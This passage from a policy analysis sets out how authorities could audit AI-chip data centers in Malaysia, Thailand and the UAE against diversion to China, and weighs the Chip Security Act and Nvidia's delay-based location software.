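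BIS had planned to name each approved data center and its location in the regulations, according to its announcement of the program. Whether it approved any is not publicly known. After BIS said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, operators in Malaysia could again buy chips without a license, so they had little reason to apply. The November 2026 rule describes that framework as one that "has never been enforced", The Vanguard USA reported. BIS therefore probably never tested these audit duties in a Southeast Asian hub.

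### What the UAE agreed to

The United States and the UAE made a technology cooperation deal in May 2025. The main public text on chip access is a rule that took effect on July 10, 2026, Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates Under the Export Administration* (2026). It lets three groups in the UAE receive AI chips without a license:

- government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or government contractors
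- two Emirati AI companies, G42 and Core42
- eight US companies and their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI

Every other buyer still needs a license, although BIS intends to look favorably on applications involving MGX, another Emirati company. New companies can ask to join the list. The Commerce Secretary, after consulting the Secretary of State and the national security adviser, must decide within 30 days. BIS considers the applicant's compliance record and ability to comply.

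The rule sets no half-yearly chip count, customer report, security certification or schedule of inspections for approved recipients. BIS can still make ordinary end-use checks and has an export control officer in the UAE. The May 2025 deal or letters to individual companies may contain stricter terms. By comparison, the January 2026 rule on selling some older chips to China covers the buyer's physical security and its procedures for preventing unauthorized remote access, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

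Trust in the UAE rests more on the alliance than on audits. BIS's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) presents the upgrade as recognition of a major defense partner. The defense partnership may be a reasonable basis for trusting the government, but it says little about whether a particular company keeps track of its servers.

Approval does not override the US rules on prohibited uses and users, including the 12 million TPP limit on serving Chinese companies. G42 would therefore need a license to receive chips for a data center that exceeded that limit. The approvals for G42 and Core42 expire on April 6, 2027, unless BIS decides otherwise. Under the rule, the two companies are expected either to become US companies by then or to reapply. If they reapply, BIS could ask for an independent chip count before renewing their approvals.

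According to Holland & Knight, the November 2026 rule abolished the VEU program but kept the license requirement for the UAE and the exception for approved companies. The United States therefore still has a list of trusted buyers but no longer imposes the detailed audit duties.

### From the factory list to the server hall

Neither arrangement describes a complete audit. Suppose an operator in Johor says it has 10,000 H100s in 1,250 servers. At about $31,000 each, the average in the Super Micro case, the chips would be worth $310 million.

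The auditor should begin with serial numbers from the manufacturers, because the operator could leave diverted chips off its own list. Nvidia can list the chips it sold to a server maker, and the server maker can match them to individual servers and buyers, as Gigabyte did with the Shanghai rack. The manufacturers' records show the original buyers but not what happened after a resale, so the auditor should ask them for the serial numbers of everything shipped to the data center's address as well as everything sold to the operator.

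The auditor next checks the manufacturers' figures against customs and delivery records. If the manufacturers list 10,400 chips for this operator and carriers delivered 10,000, the auditor has 400 chips to ask about before visiting. US export declarations could have helped with approved data centers, because *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES C76*, a notice about the US filing system, introduced separate codes for shipments to them. Servers shipped directly from Taiwan would not normally appear in that system, so the auditor may have to rely on delivery notes for those. The auditor should get the notes from the carrier, since a buyer can forge its own copies. These records can show that the servers arrived, but not whether they are still there.

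At the data center, the auditor can count all the racks and servers in a day or two and then read the serial numbers of a sample. A label on the outside of a server is weak evidence because someone could print a copy. It is better to switch the server on and read the numbers from the chips with the auditor's own software, and to open a few servers. These checks would also have made it harder for the Super Micro defendants to pretend, as they allegedly did, that missing servers were in storage.

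Auditors should also pick some servers from the floor and look for them on the manufacturers' list, which can expose machines that the operator borrowed from another site for the day. If the operator has several sites, auditors should visit them at the same time. A good count proves that the hardware was there that day, but it doesn't show who was using it.

### How many chips to check

Checking every chip is slow, and a fairly small random sample can reveal a large diversion. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 chips (2 percent) are missing and the auditor looks for 150 serial numbers chosen at random. Each has a 98 percent chance of being present, so the chance that all 150 are present is about:

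0.98^150 ≈ 0.048

The auditor therefore has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one gap. The table shows how that chance changes with the number missing.

| Chips missing out of 10,000 | Chance that a sample of 150 finds a gap | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | More than 99.9% | About 60 |
| 200 | 95% | About 150 |
| 100 | 78% | About 300 |
| 10 | 14% | About 2,600 |

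A sample of 150 with no chips missing is thus good evidence against a loss of several hundred chips, but almost no evidence against a loss of ten. For a given share of missing chips, the size of the data center hardly affects the chance of detection. If 2 percent of 100,000 chips were missing, a sample of 150 would still have about a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them.

The calculation assumes that the list is accurate and that the auditor chooses the sample freely. If the operator has removed the 200 missing chips from the list, every chip in the sample will be there and the audit will not detect the missing ones. If the operator can steer the auditor to one hall, it can make sure no chips are missing from that hall.

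Auditors need to count their sample in servers because thieves and smugglers usually take whole servers. Each server holds eight chips, so an auditor might open only 19 servers and record 152 chips. But if 25 of the 1,250 servers are missing, a sample of 19 has only about a 32 percent chance of including one of them. The auditor needs to look for about 150 different servers to get the expected protection. For large racks of 72 chips, checking every rack is simpler.

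If one chip is missing from a sample of 150, the total loss could be a handful of chips or more than 300. The missing chip may also be at a repair shop. The auditor should ask for an explanation, check it with someone other than the operator and, if it fails that check, count every chip.

### Who is using the chips

The auditor must then identify the tenants by obtaining each one's registration documents, tracing its owners and finding out who finances and runs it. Registers can prove who legally owns a company but are less reliable on who controls it, as the Megaspeed affair showed.

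Loans are worth checking too. The 2025 VEU guidelines required operators to report debts to companies headquartered in China. That requirement might have missed a loan like the one Speedmatrix received from Apex, Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, because the guidelines referred to the lender's headquarters, not its parent's.

Contracts, bills and usage logs show how much computing power each tenant has. The auditor can compare these records with the site's capacity. In a 730-hour month, 10,000 chips can provide 7.3 million chip-hours. If the bills add up to 5 million, the other 2.3 million should be idle time, maintenance or the operator's own work, and the auditor can check the logs for those hours.

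Bills can also help an auditor apply the 12 million TPP limit. A tenant that used more than about 553,000 H100-hours in a month must have had more than 757 chips at some point, which is over the limit. A tenant with a smaller bill may still have exceeded the limit, for example by using 2,000 chips for a few days, so the auditor needs the logs to find the peak number of chips used.

The operator controls the logs and could edit them, so the auditor should compare them with bank receipts and records held by tenants. Even unaltered logs may identify only the account that rented the chips. If a Singapore company resells the capacity to a Chinese customer, that customer may appear only in the Singapore company's records. The operator's contract should therefore give the auditor the right to examine resellers.

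Auditors can check billing records against electricity use, which tenants cannot easily falsify. At 700 watts each, 10,000 H100s use about 7 megawatts, not counting cooling and other equipment. If the billing records show half the chips idle while the meters show the hall running near full power, someone is probably using unrecorded computing power. But meters would not reveal the 200 missing chips, which would draw only 0.14 megawatts.

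### Repeat visits, repairs and replacements

An unannounced second visit, using the serial numbers from the first, makes it riskier to move servers after a count. It also improves the odds of finding a smaller diversion. If 50 of the 10,000 chips are missing at both visits, one sample of 150 has a 53 percent chance of detecting the loss, and two separate samples have a 78 percent chance.

How much notice an operator gets before an audit matters more than how often audits happen. An operator that has two weeks to prepare might bring missing servers back or explain their absence with new paperwork. Auditors may have to give some notice to meet with staff, but they can count the hardware first and hold the meetings later.

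Diverted chips can easily be disguised as failed ones, because failed chips leave the building legitimately. If 3 percent of the chips in the example failed each year, 300 would go out for repair or disposal, more than the 200 that the sample is designed to detect. For every part that leaves, the operator should record its serial number, the reason, the carrier and the serial number of its replacement. The auditor can then ask the manufacturer whether it received the old part.

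If the operator scraps chips locally, the auditor should see some of them before the recycler destroys them and have a laboratory test a few that the operator calls broken. Without a serial number and a witness, a recycler's certificate shows only that someone claimed to destroy a chip, not that the chip was broken or that it was the right one.

### Trade secrets and tenant privacy

Operators have good reasons to be wary of this much access. Customer names and prices are valuable to competitors. Usage logs can reveal when an AI company is training a large model and how much it is spending. A report showing where thousands of chips are and where their security is weak would also help thieves. BIS recognized part of this concern in January 2025, when it let approved operators publish a corporate address instead of the data center's location.

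Tenants may also object to foreign officials seeing their records, and privacy or banking laws may forbid some disclosures. The 2024 rule excused applicants from listing customers when a law prohibited it. That exception is necessary, but auditors should ask which law applies. A confidentiality clause that the operator wrote is not a legal prohibition, and the operator can change it in new contracts.

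Auditors can do most of the audit without seeing the content of anyone's work. To apply the US limit, they need each tenant's identity and owners, the number of chips assigned to it, and the dates. The operator can hide prices and let auditors read the logs on its premises without taking copies. The final report can use code numbers for tenants that raise no concerns. Governments would also need to punish leaks and bar auditors from working for the operator's competitors for some time.

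Some conflicts would remain. Checking the US exemption for recommender systems requires detailed job records, but it would be fair to demand these records only from operators that claim the exemption.

### Workload and skills

The table breaks down a year's auditing work at one data center. The total matches the 16 person-weeks in the estimate for Malaysia. The individual figures are also assumptions, since there are no published records of such audits.

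| Task | Person-days |
|---|---|
| Comparing manufacturer, customs and delivery records | 10 |
| Counting servers and reading serial numbers | 8 |
| Tracing tenants and their owners | 15 |
| Checking contracts, bills and logs | 20 |
| Checking power data, repairs and disposals | 7 |
| Writing the report and resolving discrepancies | 10 |
| Two short visits without notice | 10 |
| Total | 80 |

Malaysia has at least 55 operating data centers and Thailand more than 60. If an auditor works 220 days a year:

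115 × 80 = 9,200 person-days

9,200 ÷ 220 ≈ 42 auditors

If all 25 of BIS's overseas enforcement officials did nothing but audits, they could audit about 69 of the 115 sites a year. An export control officer who makes 147 ordinary checks a year spends about a day and a half on each, so one full audit would take more time than 50 of those checks.

The estimate is probably too high for a first year, because many of these buildings may hold no controlled chips. If import and manufacturer records ruled out two thirds of them, 14 auditors would be enough. The estimate could be too low for sites with dozens of tenants, each with several layers of owners.

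The number of chips matters less to the audit workload than the number of sites and tenants. Dylan Patel, an industry analyst, said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that Malaysia had been adding around three gigawatts of data center capacity over a few years. If that growth comes as larger halls, the samples stay about the same size, but if it comes as more sites and tenants, the workload rises almost in proportion.

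A hub that wanted to run such audits would need:

- a legal right to enter without notice, copy records and question staff, which should also cover tenants' own servers in colocation buildings
- engineers who can read serial numbers from running machines, and accountants who can follow cloud bills
- access to foreign company registers, shareholder records and bank information, through agreements with other governments where necessary
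- confidentiality rules that allow auditors to share serial numbers with manufacturers and other governments while protecting tenants' data
- a laboratory that can tell whether a chip is genuine and whether a supposedly failed one still works

A government can obtain the right to enter a data center without a new law by making entry a condition of approval, as the VEU program does. But this works only while the operator wants more chips. Withdrawing approval does not bring back servers that have already left, and an operator planning to close loses little from it.

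### Government, vendor or private auditors

The choice of auditor affects what an audit can find as well as what it costs.

| Auditor | Independence | Who pays | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government | Does not profit from the sale, but may want investment or good diplomatic relations | Taxpayers, or operators through fees | Can use legal powers and confidential information | Has few technical staff |
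| Chip or server maker | Profits from the sale | The maker, which may raise its prices | Has serial numbers and knows the hardware | Has a reason to accept weak explanations |
| Private firm | Depends on who chooses and pays it | Usually the operator | Can hire specialists quickly | Cannot compel anyone to answer |

The Super Micro and Megaspeed cases give little reason to rely on vendors' audits alone. Operators may also resist showing customer records to a supplier that sells to their competitors. But no audit can work well without the manufacturers' lists of serial numbers, so governments should require vendors to provide them even if someone else conducts the audit.

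Hiring a private firm is probably the quickest way to add staff. At an assumed $1,500 per person-day, the 80-day audit would cost $120,000, about 0.04 percent of the value of the 10,000 chips. The 200 missing chips in the example would be worth $6.2 million. Auditing all 115 sites would cost about $13.8 million a year, roughly a ninth of the 2026 budget of BIS's enforcement unit. Large operators could easily afford the fee for an audit, but a fixed fee would be harder on a small data center with a few dozen servers.

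An operator that chooses and pays its own auditor can replace a strict one with a lenient one. The January 2026 rule on chip sales to China is a partial model for preventing this. Under the rule, an independent laboratory in the United States must verify a chip's performance before export (Federal Register, 2026). As Pillsbury explains, the laboratory chooses which chips in a batch to test, must meet conflict-of-interest rules and cannot be controlled by a Chinese company. Testing a chip before it leaves the United States is much easier than tracing thousands of chips afterward, but the same safeguards could apply to data center auditors.

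The best arrangement is probably to divide the work between private firms and government officials. The host government would collect the fees, assign a private firm to each data center and change the firm every few years. The firm would count the hardware and examine the bills. Government officials would draw the random sample, investigate ownership and repeat a small share of the counts without telling the firm in advance. If BIS received the serial numbers and a list of any unexplained gaps, it could use them in license decisions without seeing every tenant's records.

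## Checking a chip's location electronically: the Chip Security Act and Nvidia's software

An auditor who reads serial numbers on site learns where the chips were that day, while a check over the internet could run every day without anyone traveling. The method that researchers and US lawmakers discuss most uses the time a signal takes to reach a chip and return.

### How a delay check works

The chip maker or a regulator sets up a landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known address. Advanced AI chips already hold a secret key that they can use to prove their identity, a process called attestation. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe how to combine the two. For a chip in Johor, the check would go like this:

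1. The landmark server sends the chip a challenge, such as a new random number, and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
3. The server stops the clock and verifies the signature.

The signature identifies the chip, and because the number is new each time, nobody can send an old reply again. The delay limits how far away the chip can be. Signals in optical fiber cover about 200 km per millisecond (ms) and have to travel both ways, so:

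maximum distance in km = 200 × round trip in ms ÷ 2

If a server in Johor gets a valid reply after 4 ms, the chip is at most 200 km/ms × 4 ms ÷ 2 = 400 km away. It could be in Singapore, Kuala Lumpur or part of Sumatra, but it cannot be in China. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is nearly 2,000 km from Johor, and a reply from there would take at least 19 ms. The chip needs a little time to compute the signature, so it is probably closer than 400 km.

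A long delay proves much less. A reply after 40 ms could come from a chip up to 4,000 km away, a range that includes much of China, or from a chip in Johor with a poor connection. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) points out that indirect routes and network congestion make delay a less reliable measure of distance. Both can only add time, so the server should measure repeatedly and use the fastest reply. If every reply is slow, the chip's location is still unknown.

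The landmark server therefore has to be near the data center. Bangkok is about 800 km from the nearest part of China, so a server there would need to receive a reply in under 8 ms to rule China out. To tell Johor from Singapore, a regulator would have to combine measurements from several servers, and small timing errors would matter much more.

Avellar and Grunewald warn that an operator could use unusually fast private links to make a chip seem closer to a landmark server than it is. This would deceive a server that judges distance by ordinary internet speeds, but not one that uses the physical limit. Even light in a vacuum covers only 300 km per ms, so a reply that arrives 4 ms after the request could come from no more than 600 km away. It would be a more serious problem if someone obtained a chip's key or took control of a landmark server.

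### How well it has worked in tests

Very little evidence about the method is public. Avellar and Grunewald say that a rudimentary version has worked on Nvidia's H100, but they give no error rates. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates the method as highly feasible within two to four years, but with "relatively low precision". By September 2026 Avellar and Grunewald thought the method could be ready in about a year.

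Low precision is a limited problem in Southeast Asia, because regulators mainly need to know whether a chip is in China, not which building it is in. But they would also need to know how often the method fails. A useful trial would put chips at known addresses in Malaysia, Thailand and Singapore and measure how many passed the location check at different times of day. It would also include chips far outside the permitted area, with their operators trying to make them pass. No such trial is publicly known.

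The method looks cheap. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that developing the firmware, the software built into the chip, would cost under $1 million, and that a landmark network would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Full audits of the 115 operating data centers in Malaysia and Thailand would cost about $13.8 million a year under the earlier assumptions, but would also examine tenants.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

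Senator Tom Cotton introduced the *Chip Security Act* in the U.S. Senate on May 8, 2025, and the Senate referred it to its Banking Committee. The bill would have required location checks for every exported AI chip within 180 days of becoming law.

The U.S. House of Representatives worked on a looser version. Its *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a replacement text written by July 2025, let sellers use on-site audits or company certifications instead. In June 2026, Representative Bill Huizenga of Michigan proposed adding a longer text, the House's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), to the annual defense bill. The table compares the amendment with Cotton's bill.

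| | Senate bill, May 2025 | House amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What a chip needs before export, reexport or transfer within a country | Location verification | A "chip security mechanism", which can be an audit, an attestation by a trusted company, a delay check or another method |
| Deadline after the bill becomes law | 180 days | One year, with a report to Congress after 210 days and a proposed rule after 270 |
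| Reports to BIS | License holders must report credible information that a chip is in the wrong place, has gone to another user or has been the target of tampering | BIS may require a report when a mechanism cannot confirm that a chip has stayed out of a country of concern |
| Chip register | Commerce may keep one, with each chip's location and user | The same, and Commerce may demand information from anyone in the supply chain |

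Under the June text, Commerce could comply without requiring any electronic checks. The text allows different methods for different regions and companies, so Commerce could also require delay checks in Malaysia while accepting attestations from American cloud companies. That flexibility is sensible while the accuracy of delay checks is unknown. But an attestation is a company's own statement about its chips, and auditing it requires inspectors.

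The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its version of the Chip Security Act on March 26, 2026, according to the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). The vote was unanimous, but only the committee voted, so descriptions of it as approval by Congress are wrong.

As of December 4, 2026, the Act was not law. House and Senate leaders had agreed to include it in the final defense bill, and Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval they needed, consented on December 3, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Both chambers still had to pass the defense bill, which they have done every year for half a century.

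The leaders had not yet published the final text. Eastland writes that it would require "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism", which is closer to the June amendment than to Cotton's bill. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* says chipmakers would have to track their chips and notify the government of suspected diversion, which sounds more like the 2025 bill. If the final text keeps the June deadlines and the president signs the bill at the end of December, Commerce would have to report to Congress by late July 2027, propose a rule by late September and have the requirement in force by the end of that year.

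The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that BIS would need ten more employees, at a cost of $12 million through 2031, to write the regulations, process licenses, find unlicensed exporters and prepare reports. Ten people could run a register and follow up some alerts, but not also audit data centers across Southeast Asia.

The register might be more valuable to Malaysia than the location checks. Malaysia's trade minister has asked Washington for a list of chip importers, which a register of serial numbers, locations and users would contain. However, the June text does not require Commerce to create the register or share it with other governments.

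### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia already has software that can estimate a chip's location from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers. It had demonstrated the software privately by December 2025, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Reportedly Builds Location Verification Tech That Could Help Fight Chip Smuggling*. An Nvidia official said it would be about as precise as other internet-based location services. That may be enough to identify a country, but Nvidia has published no measured accuracy.

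The location feature is part of Fleet Intelligence, a service mainly for managing data centers. It became generally available in May 2026 at no charge (Converge Digest, 2026). The operator installs a small program called an agent on its servers, which sends readings about the chips to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. Nvidia says the service also uses attestation to verify the chips' integrity.

TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that attestation works only on the two newest chip generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The service can monitor older Hopper chips, including the H100 and H200, but without attestation there is weaker evidence that a particular chip sent the readings. The prototype on the H100 suggests that Nvidia could extend attestation to Hopper.

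Operators decide whether to install the agent. By default, they do not have to share their chips' location with Nvidia or the US government, and Nvidia has said that regulators who want the data would ask the operator, according to Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá rastrear sus chips a los socios de nube* (2026). The software can help an honest operator support its records in a BIS audit, but a dishonest operator can choose not to install it.

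Nvidia has since reduced that choice for some customers. In early November 2026, Southeast Asian cloud companies learned that they must enroll to become official Nvidia partners, who get preferred access to chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* noted that Nvidia had not clarified whether existing partners had to enroll too. On November 30, Nvidia said it would require some specialized AI cloud providers outside the United States to use the software, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Nvidia also promised to check customers' sites after delivery. TecnoAndroid notes that Nvidia did not say when the requirement would start or how it would establish location in BIS audits.

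The announcement weakens one argument against the Act. Eastland recalls that an industry group including Nvidia had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. Nvidia now requires some of its customers to use chip tracking, so the company evidently considers it workable, although its accuracy is still unproven.

CBS News reported that Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips. That is fewer than the roughly 148,000 that Megaspeed alone may have imported. The operators that enrolled voluntarily are probably not the ones most likely to divert chips. A front company that buys servers from a distributor may never seek partner status, so Nvidia would have to make distributors and server makers pass the requirement on to every buyer.

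### What location checks would add to inspections

Avellar and Grunewald recommend starting with delay checks, followed by a video inspection if something looks wrong and a visit if doubt remains. This makes good use of officials' time, because an officer in Singapore who knew that 300 chips at one data center in Johor had stopped responding would have a reason to go there first. Daily checks would also reveal the loss of contact within a day, rather than at the next visit.

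Electronic checks would also make some deceptions harder. Avellar and Grunewald report that the alleged Super Micro conspirators showed inspectors non-working replicas with copied labels and serial numbers. A replica has no genuine key, so it could not answer a challenge. But if the company said the servers were in storage, nobody would expect them to answer, and an inspector would have to switch some on to test them.

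The method's largest gap is that it works only after someone has installed and connected the chip, so it cannot locate a server in a crate, a warehouse or a free trade zone. If smugglers divert servers in transit, as alleged in the Super Micro case, the only electronic sign is that the chips never check in.

BIS could make that lack of response informative by setting a deadline for the first check. If a buyer in Thailand received 1,000 servers and none had responded after 90 days, the supplier would have to find out why before sending more. Some buyers would have a good explanation, such as a delayed power connection, and could show an auditor the unopened boxes. BIS or the manufacturer would need a list of every chip sold to know which ones had not responded.

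Electronic checks would reduce auditors' work only modestly. In the 80-day audit estimated earlier, counting servers and making two unannounced visits take 18 days. If electronic checks replaced all 18, auditors would still need 62 days for shipping records, tenants, bills and reports. For the 115 data centers in Malaysia and Thailand, the number of auditors needed would fall from about 42 to 32. A stronger reason to use electronic checks is that they would run between visits.

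### False alarms

Servers go offline for many innocent reasons, including maintenance, power cuts and network faults. How much trouble this causes depends on how many chips are really missing. Suppose an operator should have 10,000 chips, 200 have gone to China, and 1 percent of those still on site fail the check on a given day:

9,800 × 0.01 = 98 false alarms

98 + 200 = 298 silent chips, of which 67 percent are missing

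If only 20 of the 10,000 chips were missing, about 100 of the remaining 9,980 would also fail to respond, so 17 percent of the unresponsive chips would be missing. An inspector who visited the site for every unresponsive chip would usually find it still there.

Waiting a few days would clear most of these alarms, because honest operators repair faults and reconnect their chips. The June text requires Commerce to allow a reasonable time for this. Chips that break permanently should be a smaller problem. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 A100 and H100 chips in which the operator replaced about 0.45 percent a year. At that rate, a site with 10,000 chips would replace about 45 a year. If 200 of its chips didn't respond for a month, ordinary breakage probably wouldn't be the reason.

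A fault can also stop all the chips at a site from responding, and a dishonest operator could claim one while moving servers. BIS could ask the internet provider whether there was an outage and require the same chips to respond again by a fixed date. If they did, BIS would know they were back in place, but not where they had been in the meantime.

### Chips already sold

A new requirement would do nothing about the hundreds of thousands of chips that Epoch AI estimates have already reached China, because their owners have no reason to install tracking software. The June text applies when someone exports, reexports or transfers a chip, so it also would not automatically cover a server that has been in Johor since 2024.

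Manufacturers could still offer an update for chips already in the region, and BIS could make installing it a condition of further licenses. Operators that wanted more chips would then have a reason to enroll their old ones.

For chips that cannot respond reliably, Avellar and Grunewald suggest random return requests. BIS would pick a serial number and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship that chip to a nearby US embassy or commercial office. The short deadline would make it hard to bring a chip back from China in time. They consider the burden on operators small because data centers already replace failed chips. But removing a chip from a running server interrupts customers' work, and embassies would need secure storage and people who can recognize a fake. The method would be better suited to checking a few suspicious sites than a whole country.

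### The dispute over hidden access

China's main cybersecurity regulator has summoned Nvidia for questioning about whether its chips contain backdoors, or hidden ways to get around their security. According to Republic World, American calls for location verification prompted the questioning. Nvidia strongly denies that its chips have backdoors, and software experts said Nvidia could add a location check without weakening the chips.

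The experts are right that a chip can answer a challenge without accepting commands or revealing a customer's data. Nvidia says nobody can use the software to disable a chip. TecnoAndroid describes the Fleet Intelligence agent as read-only and open source, so an operator's engineers can inspect it. But they can't inspect the chip's firmware or how Nvidia's cloud service uses the readings in the same way, so a suspicious customer still has to trust Nvidia to some degree.

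Critics had some grounds for concern about the original Senate bill, which directed Commerce to study ways to modify the functionality of illegally acquired chips and ways to verify what work a chip was doing. The June text drops both. It adds that nothing in the section directs Commerce to require a kill switch, a geofence (a feature that disables a chip outside a permitted area), any change to hardware, or anything that meaningfully undermines cybersecurity. This should reassure customers, but it doesn't prohibit Commerce from requiring such measures, because the text leaves its other enforcement powers intact.

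Added software can also contain bugs that attackers could exploit. The June text requires Commerce to study such vulnerabilities before it adds stronger mechanisms later. An independent security test before the first rule takes effect would be better, because every exported AI chip could soon depend on the same code.

Customers who don't worry about backdoors may still dislike the data collection. Nvidia's terms for its attestation service let the company collect IP addresses and certificates that identify each chip. Readings on how busy the chips are could reveal an operator's business to its supplier. A location check needs only the chip's identity, the time and the length of the delay. If an independent body ran the landmark servers and reported only failures, operators in Malaysia or Thailand would have less reason to object. This arrangement would also remove Nvidia's conflict of interest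 in deciding whether its own customers had passed.

Distrust could cost Nvidia sales. Nvidia has less to lose in China than before because it has stopped selling licensed H200s there, although Eastland reports that less advanced chips still brought in $2.4 billion in the three months to October 2026. The larger risk is that buyers elsewhere choose foreign chips without tracking. The June text lets Commerce waive the requirements if they burden US competitiveness too much. Commerce must first show Congress detailed figures and explain why its other export control powers are not enough.

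### A chip's location and its user

Even a perfect location check would not detect a Chinese company renting chips in Johor. Under the June text, Commerce would assess ways to detect chips "illegally diverted or accessed", but the requirement itself covers only diversion to a country of concern.

BIS could state on the result of each check that it covers only location, so that an operator could not present it as proof of general compliance, the way Megaspeed presented its inspections.

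Fleet Intelligence might help auditors a little in finding unrecorded use. They could compare its readings of how busy the chips are with the operator's bills, as they could with electricity meter readings, but the readings would not show who the customer was.
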